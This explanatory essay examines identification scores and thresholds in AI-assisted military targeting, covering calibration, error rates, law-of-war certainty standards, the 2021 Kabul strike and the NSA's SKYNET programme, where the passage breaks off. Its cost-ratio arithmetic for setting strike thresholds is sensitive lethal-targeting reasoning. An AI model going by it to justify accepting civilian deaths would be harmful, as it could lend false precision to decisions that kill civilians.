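# Probabilistic identification scores in AI-assisted targeting: thresholds, corroboration and human judgement

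## What an identification score says and how a threshold turns it into a nomination

Armed forces collect far more satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted calls, phone locations and social media posts from the places where they fight than their analysts can examine. Some forces now run these data through models that give a person, vehicle or building an identification score, a number for how likely the person or object is to belong to a class, such as members of an armed group, or to be a particular individual. When the score reaches a set threshold, the software puts the person or object forward as a possible target. This step, called nomination, comes before anybody approves an attack.

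Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which combines data and makes recommendations but leaves the formal decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s. Early ones relied on decision trees that experts wrote by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from data. The paper separates tools that only process intelligence, for instance by translating and summarising radio traffic, from tools that nominate targets. Even when both make the same mistake equally often, the nominating tool is more dangerous because its output is a proposal to kill someone or destroy something. The paper's examples include two Israeli systems, Lavender, which ranks people, and Gospel, which deals with buildings and other structures. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence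 analysts, and other armies disclose little about their own systems, so an invented case is the easiest place to start.

### One case from data to approval

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story about an imaginary war, follows a man named Christo. Satellite software has detected unmarked trucks at a disused community centre, and the army now logs every phone that enters the site. One of these phones sends a text. The analyst does not speak the dialect and relies on a machine translation, which contains the words "launching soon". Telecoms records match the SIM card to Christo, aged 30.

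A second model has already gone through the army's data on Christo. It computes a score from these facts, which are called features. About 20% of his Instagram followers and 30% of his Facebook connections belong to the enemy army. He called its members six times in two weeks, and hacked street cameras recorded him near one of its bases three times. The model rates residents from 1 to 10, and Christo gets a 7. The threshold is also 7, so the system nominates him as a member of the enemy army. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it, and confirms the nomination. Command quickly approves it and sends a drone.

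With a threshold of eight, no analyst would have had a nomination to review. People choose the threshold, and nothing in the data makes seven the right choice. Lowering it brings in more real targets but also more civilians.

Christo's score bears on only one of the questions the army has to settle. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the work into stages and argues that the legal duty to verify a target covers all of them. People first decide which classes of person they may lawfully attack, a step that states do not appear to hand to software. Classification then sorts individuals into or out of those classes. Finally, the attacker has to find the individual and make sure that the person in view is that individual. The first two stages concern status, meaning whether the army may lawfully attack the person, and the last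 concerns identity and location.

The seven is about status. The army's evidence of identity is a SIM registration, which shows whose name is on the card but not who is carrying the phone. The phone's signal gives only the phone's location. When the drone arrives, its software labels four people loading trucks as "military-aged males" based on their size and gait, a description that fits Christo and much of the town.

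Wolf notes that a soldier who meets someone face to face usually has to settle status or identity, seldom both. A system that scores people from files and looks for them later has to settle both, which makes error more likely. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Christo is a member and a 90% chance that the man at the site is Christo. The chance that both are true is 72%. A target can also be misidentified when nobody has made a mistake about status. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for a different building.

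Models seldom have access to the fact that makes a person a lawful target. Most of their inputs are proxy features, which correlate with being a lawful target but don't make anyone one. For example, press reports list frequent changes of phone among the signs Israel used. Fighters change phones to avoid surveillance, but other people do it because they lost one while fleeing or because they buy cheap ones that break. The strength of this evidence depends on how common the habit is in each group. If 60% of members and 20% of everyone else change phones every few months, the habit triples the odds of membership. In a town where one adult in ten is a member, that raises the chance from 10% to 25%, so the people with the habit include three civilians for every member.

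Models therefore combine many weak signs. In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows all ten signs has a 90% probability of being a member of the group. With nine signs, the probability falls to 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing. A single strong counter-sign, such as being female where the group has no known women, can cut it to 0.1%. Adding signs helps more when they are independent of each other. Christo's followers, Facebook connections and calls could all come from one fact, such as having a brother in the army, and a model that counted them as three signs would overstate the case against him.

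### When a score is a probability

Christo's seven out of ten may be only a rank, meaning that people with sevens look more like known members than people with sixes do. It is not a 70% probability. Scores between 0 and 1 are not guaranteed to be probabilities either, though they look more like them. Many models finish by computing a raw total for each class, then use a standard formula to convert the totals into numbers that add up to 1. With two classes, the formula for the "member" score is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the "member" total minus the "civilian" total. If d is 2, the score is 0.88.

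Developers often adjust these scores after training. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for doing this, including temperature scaling, which divides every raw total by a constant that developers choose to fit cases with known answers. If the constant is 2, a lead of 2 shrinks to 1 and the score falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The cases stay in the same order, but with a threshold of 0.8, the person is a nominee only before the adjustment.

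The adjustment is meant to calibrate the scores, so that about 80% of the people scored 80% are in fact members. To test calibration, developers take people whose true status they know and whose data they kept out of training, group them by score, and count the members in each group. The invented figures below cover 1,000 adults in a first town, where the developers tested the model, and 1,000 in a second town, where the army later uses it unchanged.

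| Score | Adults with that score in each town | Members among them, first town | Members among them, second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2% | 850 | 17 (2%) | 25 (3%) |
| about 20% | 50 | 11 (22%) | 9 (18%) |
| about 50% | 40 | 20 (50%) | 12 (30%) |
| about 80% | 40 | 33 (83%) | 20 (50%) |
| about 95% | 20 | 19 (95%) | 13 (65%) |

The scores can be read as probabilities in the first town, but in the second the model is overconfident, since half of the people with a score of 80% are civilians.

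The most common summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between score and outcome, weighting each row by its number of cases. It is 0.2 percentage points in the first town and 3.5 in the second. The second figure is low only because 850 of the 1,000 people are in the bottom row, where the scores are nearly right. In the top two rows, the only ones that matter at a threshold of 80%, the gap is 30 points. Anyone told that a targeting model is "well calibrated" should therefore ask how well calibrated it is near and above the threshold.

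Those rows also contain the fewest cases. Roschewitz and colleagues note that the measure depends on how the scores are grouped and is sensitive to small test sets. In the first town's top row, 19 out of 20 are members, but a group with a true rate of 85% would produce 19 or 20 about one time in six. A further problem, peculiar to war, is that the "known answers" come from intelligence files, so a good result means that the model's output matches the files, including any errors they contain.

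Research on object detectors suggests that the second town is the normal case. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors that move from one setting to another, reports that calibration often fails when they do. Scores may be too high or too low, by amounts that vary with class, object size and region. Standard repairs such as temperature scaling assume that the setting has not changed. Recalibrating is difficult without labelled examples from the new setting, and an army entering unfamiliar territory will have few of them.

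A change of location alone can make a detector much less accurate. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a project with US Army Research Laboratory funding, trained four detectors to find cars in aerial photographs of New Zealand and tested them on Utah. They scored between 53% and 63% on a standard measure of detection quality, and between 69% and 75% after retraining on synthetic pictures of Utah. These scores measure accuracy, not calibration. The team also had trouble choosing a threshold for labelling the synthetic pictures. When they tried fixed cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7, low ones let in more false cars, high ones missed real ones, and no single cut-off worked best across datasets.

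Weather and sensor conditions also affect how well scores match outcomes. In tests on satellite images, *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found existing models overconfident in cloudy areas, though the new model it presents stayed close to calibrated. Radar detectors tend to become overconfident when the echoes differ from those in training, according to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026). *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a test in fog where recalibration improved the match between scores and outcomes, but the detector still lost accuracy. It adds that thresholds tuned once on familiar scenes do not guarantee any particular rate of misses when conditions change.

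Roschewitz and colleagues ran the broadest recent test. They trained 420 models on eight image tasks, from chest X-rays to wildlife photographs, and checked calibration after changes of place, scanner or population. Models built on large pretrained ones held up better, and so did groups of models whose outputs were averaged. For single models, the most effective method was to mix a small number of unrelated pictures, photographs of textures, into the cases used for calibration. But on several tasks, better calibration under changed conditions came with worse calibration under the original ones. Developers may therefore have to choose which setting to calibrate for without knowing where the model will be used. None of the eight tasks was military, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to targeting.

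Scores can also become miscalibrated when the enemy moves. Suppose a model is calibrated in a town where one adult in five is a fighter, and half of the fighters leave, so that the share falls to one in nine. Even if the remaining fighters behave exactly as before, every score is now too high. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the standard correction, which shifts the log-odds of each score by the change in the log-odds of the whole group. For every 80 civilians, the town used to have 20 fighters and now has 10, so the group's odds have halved. A score of 80%, which means odds of 4 to 1, therefore falls to 2 to 1, or 67%. The same paper observes that calibration tends to degrade faster than accuracy, so a model can still get most cases right while its scores are misleading.

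That correction works only if somebody knows the new share and the signs still distinguish fighters from civilians as well as they did before. Fighters who learn that changing phones attracts attention can stop doing it, and civilians displaced by the war may start. The image studies do not measure this effect because their subjects, cars and lungs, do not try to evade the model. The problem is probably worse for scores based on behaviour than for scores based on images.

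### Counting the errors

Go back to the first town, where calibration is good, and set the threshold at 80%. The top two rows become nominations.

| | Members | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 80% or more: nominated | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Score below 80%: not nominated | 48 | 892 | 940 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The eight civilians with high scores are false positives, and the 48 members with low scores are false negatives, real targets that the model misses. The base rate is the share of real targets in the whole group, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%.

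Two further measures, the false positive rate and precision, are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of all civilians whom the model wrongly marks (8 of 900, or 0.9%). Precision is the share of nominated people who really are members (52 of 60, or 87%). So 13% of the nominees are civilians, about fifteen times the false positive rate, and the gap widens as real targets become rarer. The 13% is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to approve a strike on a nominee. But it is an average over all 60 nominees, and people who only just reach the threshold, as Christo did, are the weakest cases.

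In the second town the threshold still stands at 80% and the model still nominates 60 people. Now 27 of them are civilians.

News reports often give one of these measures under the name of the other, or give an "error rate" without saying which it is. Police use of live facial recognition in London is a good example because the counts are public. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the Metropolitan Police's own figure, a "false alert rate" of 0.0003% from more than three million faces. South West Londoner, a local news site, puts the "rate of false alerts" in 2025 at 0.56%, almost two thousand times higher. Both can be right because they have different denominators. The police divided the false alerts by everybody who walked past the cameras. The higher figure makes sense only as a share of alerts, since 0.56% of three million faces would be nearly 17,000 mistakes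 and the BBC reports ten.

The first kind of figure can look excellent even when the system is useless. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by a campaign group, relays the results of a British Transport Police pilot that scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones. One in 330,000 is about 0.0003%, the same rate the Metropolitan Police reported, even though the pilot's only alert was wrong. With just one alert, the pilot is weak evidence of how the system would perform over a longer run. StatsChat's *Facial recognition* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, points out that by the police's definition, not using the software would have an even lower error rate.

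Specialists can also confuse the false positive rate with precision. Wolf defines the "rate of false positives" as the rate at which a system classifies non-targets as targets, which is the false positive rate. Later in the same article, the term describes a case in which two out of ten people marked by the system are civilians, which is a statement about precision. The legal argument still holds, but a reader who applied the number from one passage to the other would badly misjudge how many civilians were at risk. To interpret any error rate reported for a targeting system, a reader needs to know what the errors were divided by.

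### Model confidence and analytic confidence

Developers often call a model's score its "confidence". Intelligence analysts use the same word for something else, and in a targeting cell the word appears in both senses on the same screen.

The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) uses separate scales for likelihood and analytic confidence. The likelihood scale ties phrases to ranges, so "likely" means roughly 55% to 75% and "highly likely" roughly 80% to 90%. It recommends words over figures because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and an exact percentage would make them look more exact than they are. Analytic confidence is rated low, moderate or high according to what the judgement rests on: the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and fast-moving the situation is. The US Office of the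 Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) also separates the two, and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers do not confuse them.

A model's score, if it is calibrated, belongs on the first scale and does not measure the quality of the evidence. Even if Christo's score of seven did correspond to a 70% chance of membership, an analyst would still have to rate the evidence behind that figure. The rating would be low because the evidence consists of unchecked translations, a SIM registration and a three-minute review.

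Keeping the likelihood and confidence scales apart has proved hard in practice. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a 2019 paper that the US government later released, found that American agencies disagreed about the criteria for confidence levels, that most products seemed to default to "moderate", and that senior readers were unsure what the levels conveyed. It also argued that the scales are distinct but not independent. It makes no sense to write that an invasion will "almost certainly" happen tomorrow but that one has low confidence in this judgement, because evidence that poor cannot justify near certainty.

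A model can give a person a score of 95% based on a few weeks of phone records, and the score doesn't reflect how thin those records are or whether the model is being used in a town where its scores no longer hold. An analyst who copies the 95% into a report as the likelihood has adopted a judgement that the evidence may not support. It is safer to treat the score as one item of evidence, look for reasons why it might be wrong in this case, and then have the analyst state their own likelihood and confidence level.

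## How sure an attacker must be under the law of war

An analyst who looks at all the evidence and puts the chance that Christo belongs to the enemy army at 70% still has to find out whether 70% is enough to attack him. The main treaty on the subject, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, contains no figure. It requires attackers to check their targets and sets a rule for cases where doubt remains. The United States never ratified it but accepts most of its targeting rules as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed.

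### The duty to verify and the rule on doubt

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something with special protection, such as a hospital.

What attackers must verify depends on the kind of target. Members of armed forces and organised armed groups are lawful targets, and so are civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. It can be hard to tell whether a civilian is doing so. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, give the example of someone digging a hole beside a road, who may or may not be planting a bomb. Lawyers also disagree about who counts as a targetable member of an armed group. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes only people whose continuing role in the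 group involves combat, while Schmitt, Schauss and many states would allow attacks on any member. A model trained to identify "members" could therefore be perfectly calibrated and still flag a payroll clerk whom the ICRC regards as a protected civilian.

Schmitt (2026) explains in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that a civilian structure becomes a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. A house where fighters no longer store weapons may fail the first condition, and a remote bridge may fail the second if losing it would hardly affect the enemy.

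Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) also creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Read literally, these rules would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained, but no army follows them that strictly. Schmitt and Schauss conclude from state practice that an attack can be lawful despite some doubt, which leaves open how much doubt is allowed.

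The diplomats who drafted the protocol considered two more exact versions of the rule but adopted neither. Australia proposed that a person whose status was in doubt should remain a civilian until somebody established otherwise. Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed protecting the person until there were reasonable grounds to think that he or she was about to commit a hostile act. The United Kingdom later said that only "substantial doubt" counts, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. One group of experts settled on the amount of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back, but that test is hard to apply without already knowing how much doubt is enough. The only firm agreement is that speculation does not justify an attack.

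A percentage would have been difficult to write into the treaty because a soldier under fire from a window has seconds to decide, while a planner may have three weeks of drone video. The standard in the ICRC's 2009 guidance is therefore the certainty reasonably achievable in the circumstances, given the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would cause. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, adds that commanders make these judgements mostly by intuition and experience, without attaching numbers to them. She doubts that anyone could set an acceptable level of uncertainty before an operation begins.

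Somebody has to enter a numerical threshold before a targeting model runs, and the same number then applies to everyone the model scores. That threshold is not necessarily the legal standard for an attack, because it only determines who is nominated as a target. An army could lawfully nominate people at 50% if later checks cleared the civilians among them. But if the later checks add nothing, the nomination threshold is in practice the level of certainty at which the army kills people.

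### American standards up to 2026

The Law of War Manual, which gives American forces the Department of Defense's view of the law, used to deny that customary law presumes people to be civilians in cases of doubt. The first edition, in 2015, argued that such a presumption could demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage fighters to hide among civilians.

A revision in July 2023 reversed this position, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in an American law journal, sets out the conditions for overcoming the presumption. A commander must honestly believe that the target is a military objective, take feasible precautions to verify it, and try to limit the risk to civilians. The commander may then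 attack despite "some doubt". The manual sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces, and the expected military advantage.

Under a passage of the revised manual that bears directly on Christo, concluding that someone is a lawful target only because he is a male of military age is mere speculation. The label that the drone's software put on the four people loading trucks therefore cannot justify an attack by itself.

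Lawyers disagree about how much the revision changed. Voss finds that the evidence needed for an attack seems to be the same in both texts. But the old text started with no presumption about a person's status, while the new one presumes the person is a civilian, and she thinks this could affect how people deal with doubt. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, object in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the American presumption is broader than the treaty's because it applies even before any doubt has arisen. They note that Norway's manual weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Elsewhere in the series, a lawyer who used to advise commanders complains that military lawyers must now recommend a presumption without being able to say how much certainty overcomes it. The complaint is fair, although the old text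 was no more exact, since it ruled out only speculation.

American commanders also work under policy standards, which can be stricter than the law. At the start of the wars in Afghanistan (2001) and Iraq (2003), US forces adopted a requirement of "positive identification", defined as "reasonable certainty" that a proposed target is a legitimate military target. In May 2013, the Obama administration introduced a higher standard for counterterrorism strikes abroad and away from active battlefields. It required "near certainty" about the target and the same certainty that no non-combatants would be injured or killed.

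Neither "reasonable certainty" nor "near certainty" has an official percentage. "Near certainty" is clearly stricter, but both are hard to place on an intelligence analyst's likelihood scale. A commander who hears "highly likely", which starts at about 80% on the British scale, could conclude that it amounts to reasonable certainty, while another could order more surveillance.

In early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed that he had President Trump's approval to repeal policy restrictions on raids and airstrikes. According to The Hill, which cited CBS News, the directive reduced executive oversight and widened the range of people US forces may target beyond the leaders of terrorist groups. The reporting does not show whether any strikes in 2026 still require near certainty. The presumption in the manual, however, is the department's reading of the law, and repealing a policy does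 not remove a legal duty.

How well forces carry out that duty also depends on their staff. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) describes a memo from leaders at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. They asked to keep all 16 of their civilian-protection staff and warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". Hegseth, the US Defense Secretary, cut the programme across the military to a handful of people, though officials said in 2026 that it might partly return. The Pentagon did not answer ProPublica's questions about the programme. Hegseth has told senior officers that he wants no more "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) accuses him of deliberately weakening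 legal oversight, in part by replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, examine whether an American attack on a school in Iran broke the law of war.

### Letting the stakes set the threshold

The "near certainty" standard applies equally to a senior commander and a guard, but several legal scholars think the required certainty should vary. Geoffrey Corn, whose proposal Schmitt and Schauss summarise, borrows graded standards from American search law. Reasonable suspicion would be enough to attack conventional military personnel and equipment. Attacking objects that normally serve civilian purposes would require probable cause, and attacking civilians who appear to be taking part in the fighting would require a preponderance of the evidence. For irregular targets far from active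 fighting, Corn would require something like clear and convincing proof.

Schmitt and Schauss use a continuous scale instead. They would tolerate more uncertainty when a target is more valuable and less when a mistake would do more harm. Under their inequality, an attack is justified only if the value of its intended effect times the probability of achieving it exceeds the value of the unintended harm times the probability of causing it.

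They then break down the two probabilities. An attack achieves its effect only if the target is correctly identified, the weapon kills or damages it, and this weakens the enemy. The attack causes the unintended harm if the identification is wrong and the weapon works. When the target is a person, the chance that the weapon works is usually the same in both cases, so it cancels out.

What remains fits in one line. Let *p* be the probability that the person is a lawful target, *B* the benefit of a right strike (discounted for the chance that the death makes no difference to the enemy), and *C* the harm of a wrong one. The attack passes if

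*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If the harm from a wrong strike equals the benefit of a correct one, the threshold is 50%. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%, and if it is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 99%. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% therefore means treating a wrong strike as 11 times as harmful, relative to the benefit of a correct one.

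The two invented towns from the calibration example illustrate the rule. The model nominated 60 people in each. Suppose *C* is nine times *B*, so each correct strike counts as +1 and each wrong one as −9.

| Town and threshold | Members attacked | Civilians attacked | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town, 80% | 52 | 8 | 52 − 72 = −20 |
| First town, 90% | 19 | 1 | 19 − 9 = +10 |
| Second town, 80% | 33 | 27 | 33 − 243 = −210 |
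| Second town, 90% | 13 | 7 | 13 − 63 = −50 |

In the first town, a threshold of 80% gives a worse result than attacking nobody, even though 87% of the nominees are members. In the second town, even the "right" threshold of 90% gives a worse result than attacking nobody, as does 80%, because a person with a score of 95% has only a 65% chance of being a member. The *p* in the rule is the real probability, so a score can be used in its place only where the model is calibrated.

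The probability *p* has to cover identity as well as status. If there is a 95% chance that Christo is a member and a 90% chance that the man on the drone video is Christo, *p* is only about 86%, below a 90% threshold.

Schmitt and Schauss offer their formulas as a way to think about uncertainty and warn against applying them mechanically, since nobody can put exact values on these effects. They decline to say where the threshold lies. But under their formulas, if the benefit of killing a commander were four times the harm of killing a civilian, the threshold would be 20%, and four out of five people attacked at that level could be civilians. This seems hard to reconcile with the rule that people whose status is in doubt count as civilians.

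Adil Haque's approach avoids that result by setting a minimum standard. As Schmitt and Schauss describe it, an attacker must always reasonably believe that the target is lawful. The evidence must clearly favour that conclusion and be reliable enough to justify any belief. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises as the target's military value falls. It rises quickly because Haque holds that killing an innocent person by mistake is worse than mistakenly sparing someone who may go on to kill. A reasonable belief might be enough to attack an insurgent leader when waiting is impossible, but an attacker might need near certainty to attack a member who does only minor administrative work.

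Schmitt and Schauss think this imports moral philosophy into law. But their own formula also needs a value for *C*, which the law doesn't supply. The floor seems worth having whatever its origin. Its second condition covers the quality of the evidence, which *p* leaves out and which intelligence analysts report separately as analytic confidence.

### Precautions and their cost

The cost rule compares striking with doing nothing. Often a force can also investigate further before deciding, and Article 57 is mainly about this option. Wolf examines what an army could do at each stage of AI-assisted targeting to avoid attacking civilians. His running example is Lavender, though he takes no position on whether press reports about it are accurate.

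Many of the precautions come before an analyst sees a name. The army first chooses a method, and if analysts working without the software would mark fewer civilians as targets, one possible precaution is to go back to them. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why the software must be worse. Developers then choose the features, and the first precaution at this stage is to measure how many civilians a given set of features marks as targets. Without this figure, nobody can work out how much any other precaution would help.

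Developers should also check who is in the training data. If most of the known fighters belong to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another, the model may learn ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter. It will then mark too many civilians as fighters in places where everyone belongs to the fighters' ethnic group.

The next choice is the threshold, which Wolf calls the sufficient probability. In his hypothetical example, 99% of the people who show every sign in a set are real targets. Only half of the real targets show every sign, however, so an army that requires the full set misses the other half. Wolf leaves it to commanders to weigh these missed targets against the extra civilians whom a looser requirement would mark as targets. Under the cost rule, they would keep lowering the threshold only while the next people it lets in have a real probability above *C*/(*B* + *C*) of being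 targets.

After the software nominates someone, a person can check for an indicator that the model did not use, or review some of the data and judge whether the case makes sense. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace how a complex model reached its score in the time that military operations allow. The value of the second check will therefore depend on the reviewer's training, working hours and understanding of the system. The army faces similar choices when it looks for the person, such as how closely a face on camera must match the one on file.

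These precautions take analysts' time, delay attacks and allow some real targets to escape. Article 57 requires only feasible precautions. States usually read "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible", taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. For Wolf, a precaution is feasible if the civilian harm it prevents outweighs the military disadvantage it causes. Halving a system's errors prevents much more civilian harm when two in ten nominees are civilians than when one in a hundred is.

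Suppose an extra hour of review identifies half of the civilians among the nominees and wrongly clears one member in ten. In the first town, at a threshold of 80%, the review spares four civilians and clears about five members. In the second, it spares 13 or 14 civilians and clears about three members, so the case for requiring it is far stronger there. But an army that has not retested its model in the second town will assume the first town's error rate still applies, and may conclude in good faith that the review does not justify the extra hour.

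Wolf's comparison is one reading of "feasible", and armies may apply a looser one. The American manual refers to "feasible precautions", without the "everything" of Article 57, and two members of Congress told the Pentagon in 2023 that leaving out the word "all" dangerously lowers the standard. The manual's examples include checking how reliable the supporting information is, comparing locations with lists of protected sites, and reviewing old targets at reasonable intervals. None of these is specific to AI, but checking reliability would reasonably include asking whether a model's scores are calibrated in the place where the army is using it.

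### Whether civilian protection can have a price

Many people will object to dividing *C* by *B* + *C* because it treats harm to civilians as acceptable when the military gain is large enough. The law supports this objection up to a point. Wolf himself notes that no state may intentionally attack civilian objects and then plead that obeying the ban would have been too burdensome. Some delegates who negotiated the protocol had a related worry about proportionality, the separate rule against attacks expected to cause excessive incidental harm to civilians. They thought that the rule compared things with no common measure, and that an attacker could easily defeat the protection by claiming a military advantage.

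Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a wrong strike and the benefit of a right one, even if no one has stated it. Someone who attacks only when at least 80% sure is acting as if a wrong strike were four times as bad as a right one is good. At 90% the ratio is nine. Only a threshold of 100% implies no finite ratio, and since some doubt almost always remains, it would rule out nearly every attack. States that reject the formula still have to choose how sure they must be to attack, and an army that uses uncalibrated scores, like Christo's seven out of ten, has chosen a threshold without knowing what probability it represents.

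The arithmetic in this reply is correct and shows that the threshold depends on the values being weighed, but it leaves open whether such weighing can justify killing someone. Haque could accept the arithmetic and still maintain that a person who is probably a civilian has a right not to be attacked, however large *B* becomes.

By this arithmetic, a fixed threshold implies a view of civilian lives that is hard to defend. Suppose that killing a commander brings ten times the benefit of killing a guard, and that the threshold is 90% for both. Mistakenly killing a civilian who resembles a commander must then count as ten times as harmful as killing one who resembles a guard.

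Fixed standards have a practical advantage, though, because the person who wants to strike cannot adjust them. Under the sliding rule, a commander might start with *C* at nine times *B*, which sets the threshold at 90%. If he then persuades himself that the target is three times as important, the threshold falls to 75%, even though he has learned nothing new about whether the man is a civilian.

Putting numbers on these decisions can also affect how people make them. American forces used to set cut-offs for how many civilian deaths a commander could accept in a strike without higher approval. The cut-off was reportedly 30 in some operations. It was meant to determine who had to approve a strike, but critics argue that people come to see that many deaths as normal. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped such cut-offs from its doctrine.

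The cost rule seems more useful for testing a threshold that an army already has than for justifying a lower one. Asking a commander whether he would defend a ratio of four to one is a good way to find out whether he meant to set the threshold at 80%. Using the rule to justify attacking someone who is probably a civilian requires estimates of *B* that are rarely reliable, and the rule on doubt is a good reason not to use it that way.

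### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

High stakes can distort *p* as well as *B*. On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Intelligence reports suggested that the local branch of Islamic State was preparing another attack and might use a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August, an American strike cell, the team that watches and assesses possible targets, followed a white Corolla around the city by drone for about eight hours. There is no public report that an AI model scored the car or its driver.

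The observers saw the driver stop at a building that they associated with the group, pick up and drop off other men, and load containers into the car. They took the containers, which held water, for explosives. The officer who could approve the strike heard that the cell was "beyond reasonably certain" that this was the vehicle it had been tracking as a threat. The cell based this on the vehicle's description, route and starting point. The missile killed three adults and seven children, all civilians. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation.

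The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, later found that the observers had wrongly matched what they saw to the intelligence they already had. He named confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and accept what supports an existing belief, as one cause. The drone video also showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. He found no violation of the law of war, under which a commander's decision is assessed on the information available to them at the time.

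A calculation with invented numbers shows how ordinary events can seem to add up to strong evidence. Suppose the odds that this Corolla was the bomber's were 1 to 100 at the start of the day, and the observers then saw six suspicious things. If they judged each to be three times as likely for a bomber as for anyone else, the odds rose to about 7 to 1, or 88%. But loading containers and giving people lifts are common in any city. If each event was really only 1.2 times as likely for a bomber, all six together raised the probability from about 1% to about 3%.

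A higher required ratio of *C* to *B* would not necessarily have prevented this, since people who believe they are "beyond reasonably certain" will give estimates that pass most thresholds. The sliding rule would have been even more permissive. If a correct strike would save 50 lives and a mistaken one would kill ten people, the threshold is 10/60, or about 17%. The rule therefore requires the least certainty when an attack seems imminent, which is also when frightened and hurried observers are most likely to overestimate *p*.

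Haque's requirement that the evidence be reliable is more directly relevant to what went wrong in Kabul, as is the duty to verify, if that duty includes looking for an innocent explanation of the containers. The observers had hours of video, but they interpreted nearly all of it in light of the same initial suspicion, so watching longer made them more confident without giving them an independent check.

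The phrase "beyond reasonably certain" had the same weakness as an untested score. To judge how reliable it was, the approving officer would have needed a record of how often strike cells had been right when they used such words in earlier cases.

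## Searching a whole population: the NSA's courier finder and facial recognition in Gaza

The strike cell in Kabul started from a tip about a white Corolla, whereas a model that searches a whole population starts with no suspect. Almost everyone it scores is a civilian, so a high score is much weaker evidence that a person is a target, even if the model's error rates stay the same.

In the first invented town, at a threshold of 80%, the model marked 52 of the 100 members and 8 of the 900 civilians. Suppose an army runs the same model on a city of a million adults, only 100 of whom are members, and the error rates stay the same. The model again marks 52 members, but also about 8,900 civilians, so only 0.6% of the people it marks are members, compared with 87% in the town.

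Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. The arithmetic is easiest in odds:

odds after a mark = odds before × (share of members marked ÷ share of civilians marked)

The model marks 52% of members and 0.89% of civilians, so a mark multiplies the odds of membership by 58.5. In the town, that turns odds of 1 to 9 into 6.5 to 1. In the city, it turns 1 to 9,999 into about 1 to 171. A marked person is more likely than not to be a member only if the multiplier exceeds the number of civilians per member. When someone searches a country for a hundred people, there are hundreds of thousands of civilians for each person sought.

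### How SKYNET looked for couriers

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried a search of this kind in Pakistan. The CIA had found Osama bin Laden by tracking an al-Qaeda courier, partly through phone-calling patterns, and the NSA's SKYNET programme looked for more couriers. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked two slide presentations about the programme, which The Intercept (2015) published.

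The test results are in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides dated June 2012. NSA analysts had a handful of phones that belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, and wanted to find others that "behave similarly". They used metadata, meaning records of where a phone was and which numbers it contacted, but not the content of calls. They scored every phone seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million phones.

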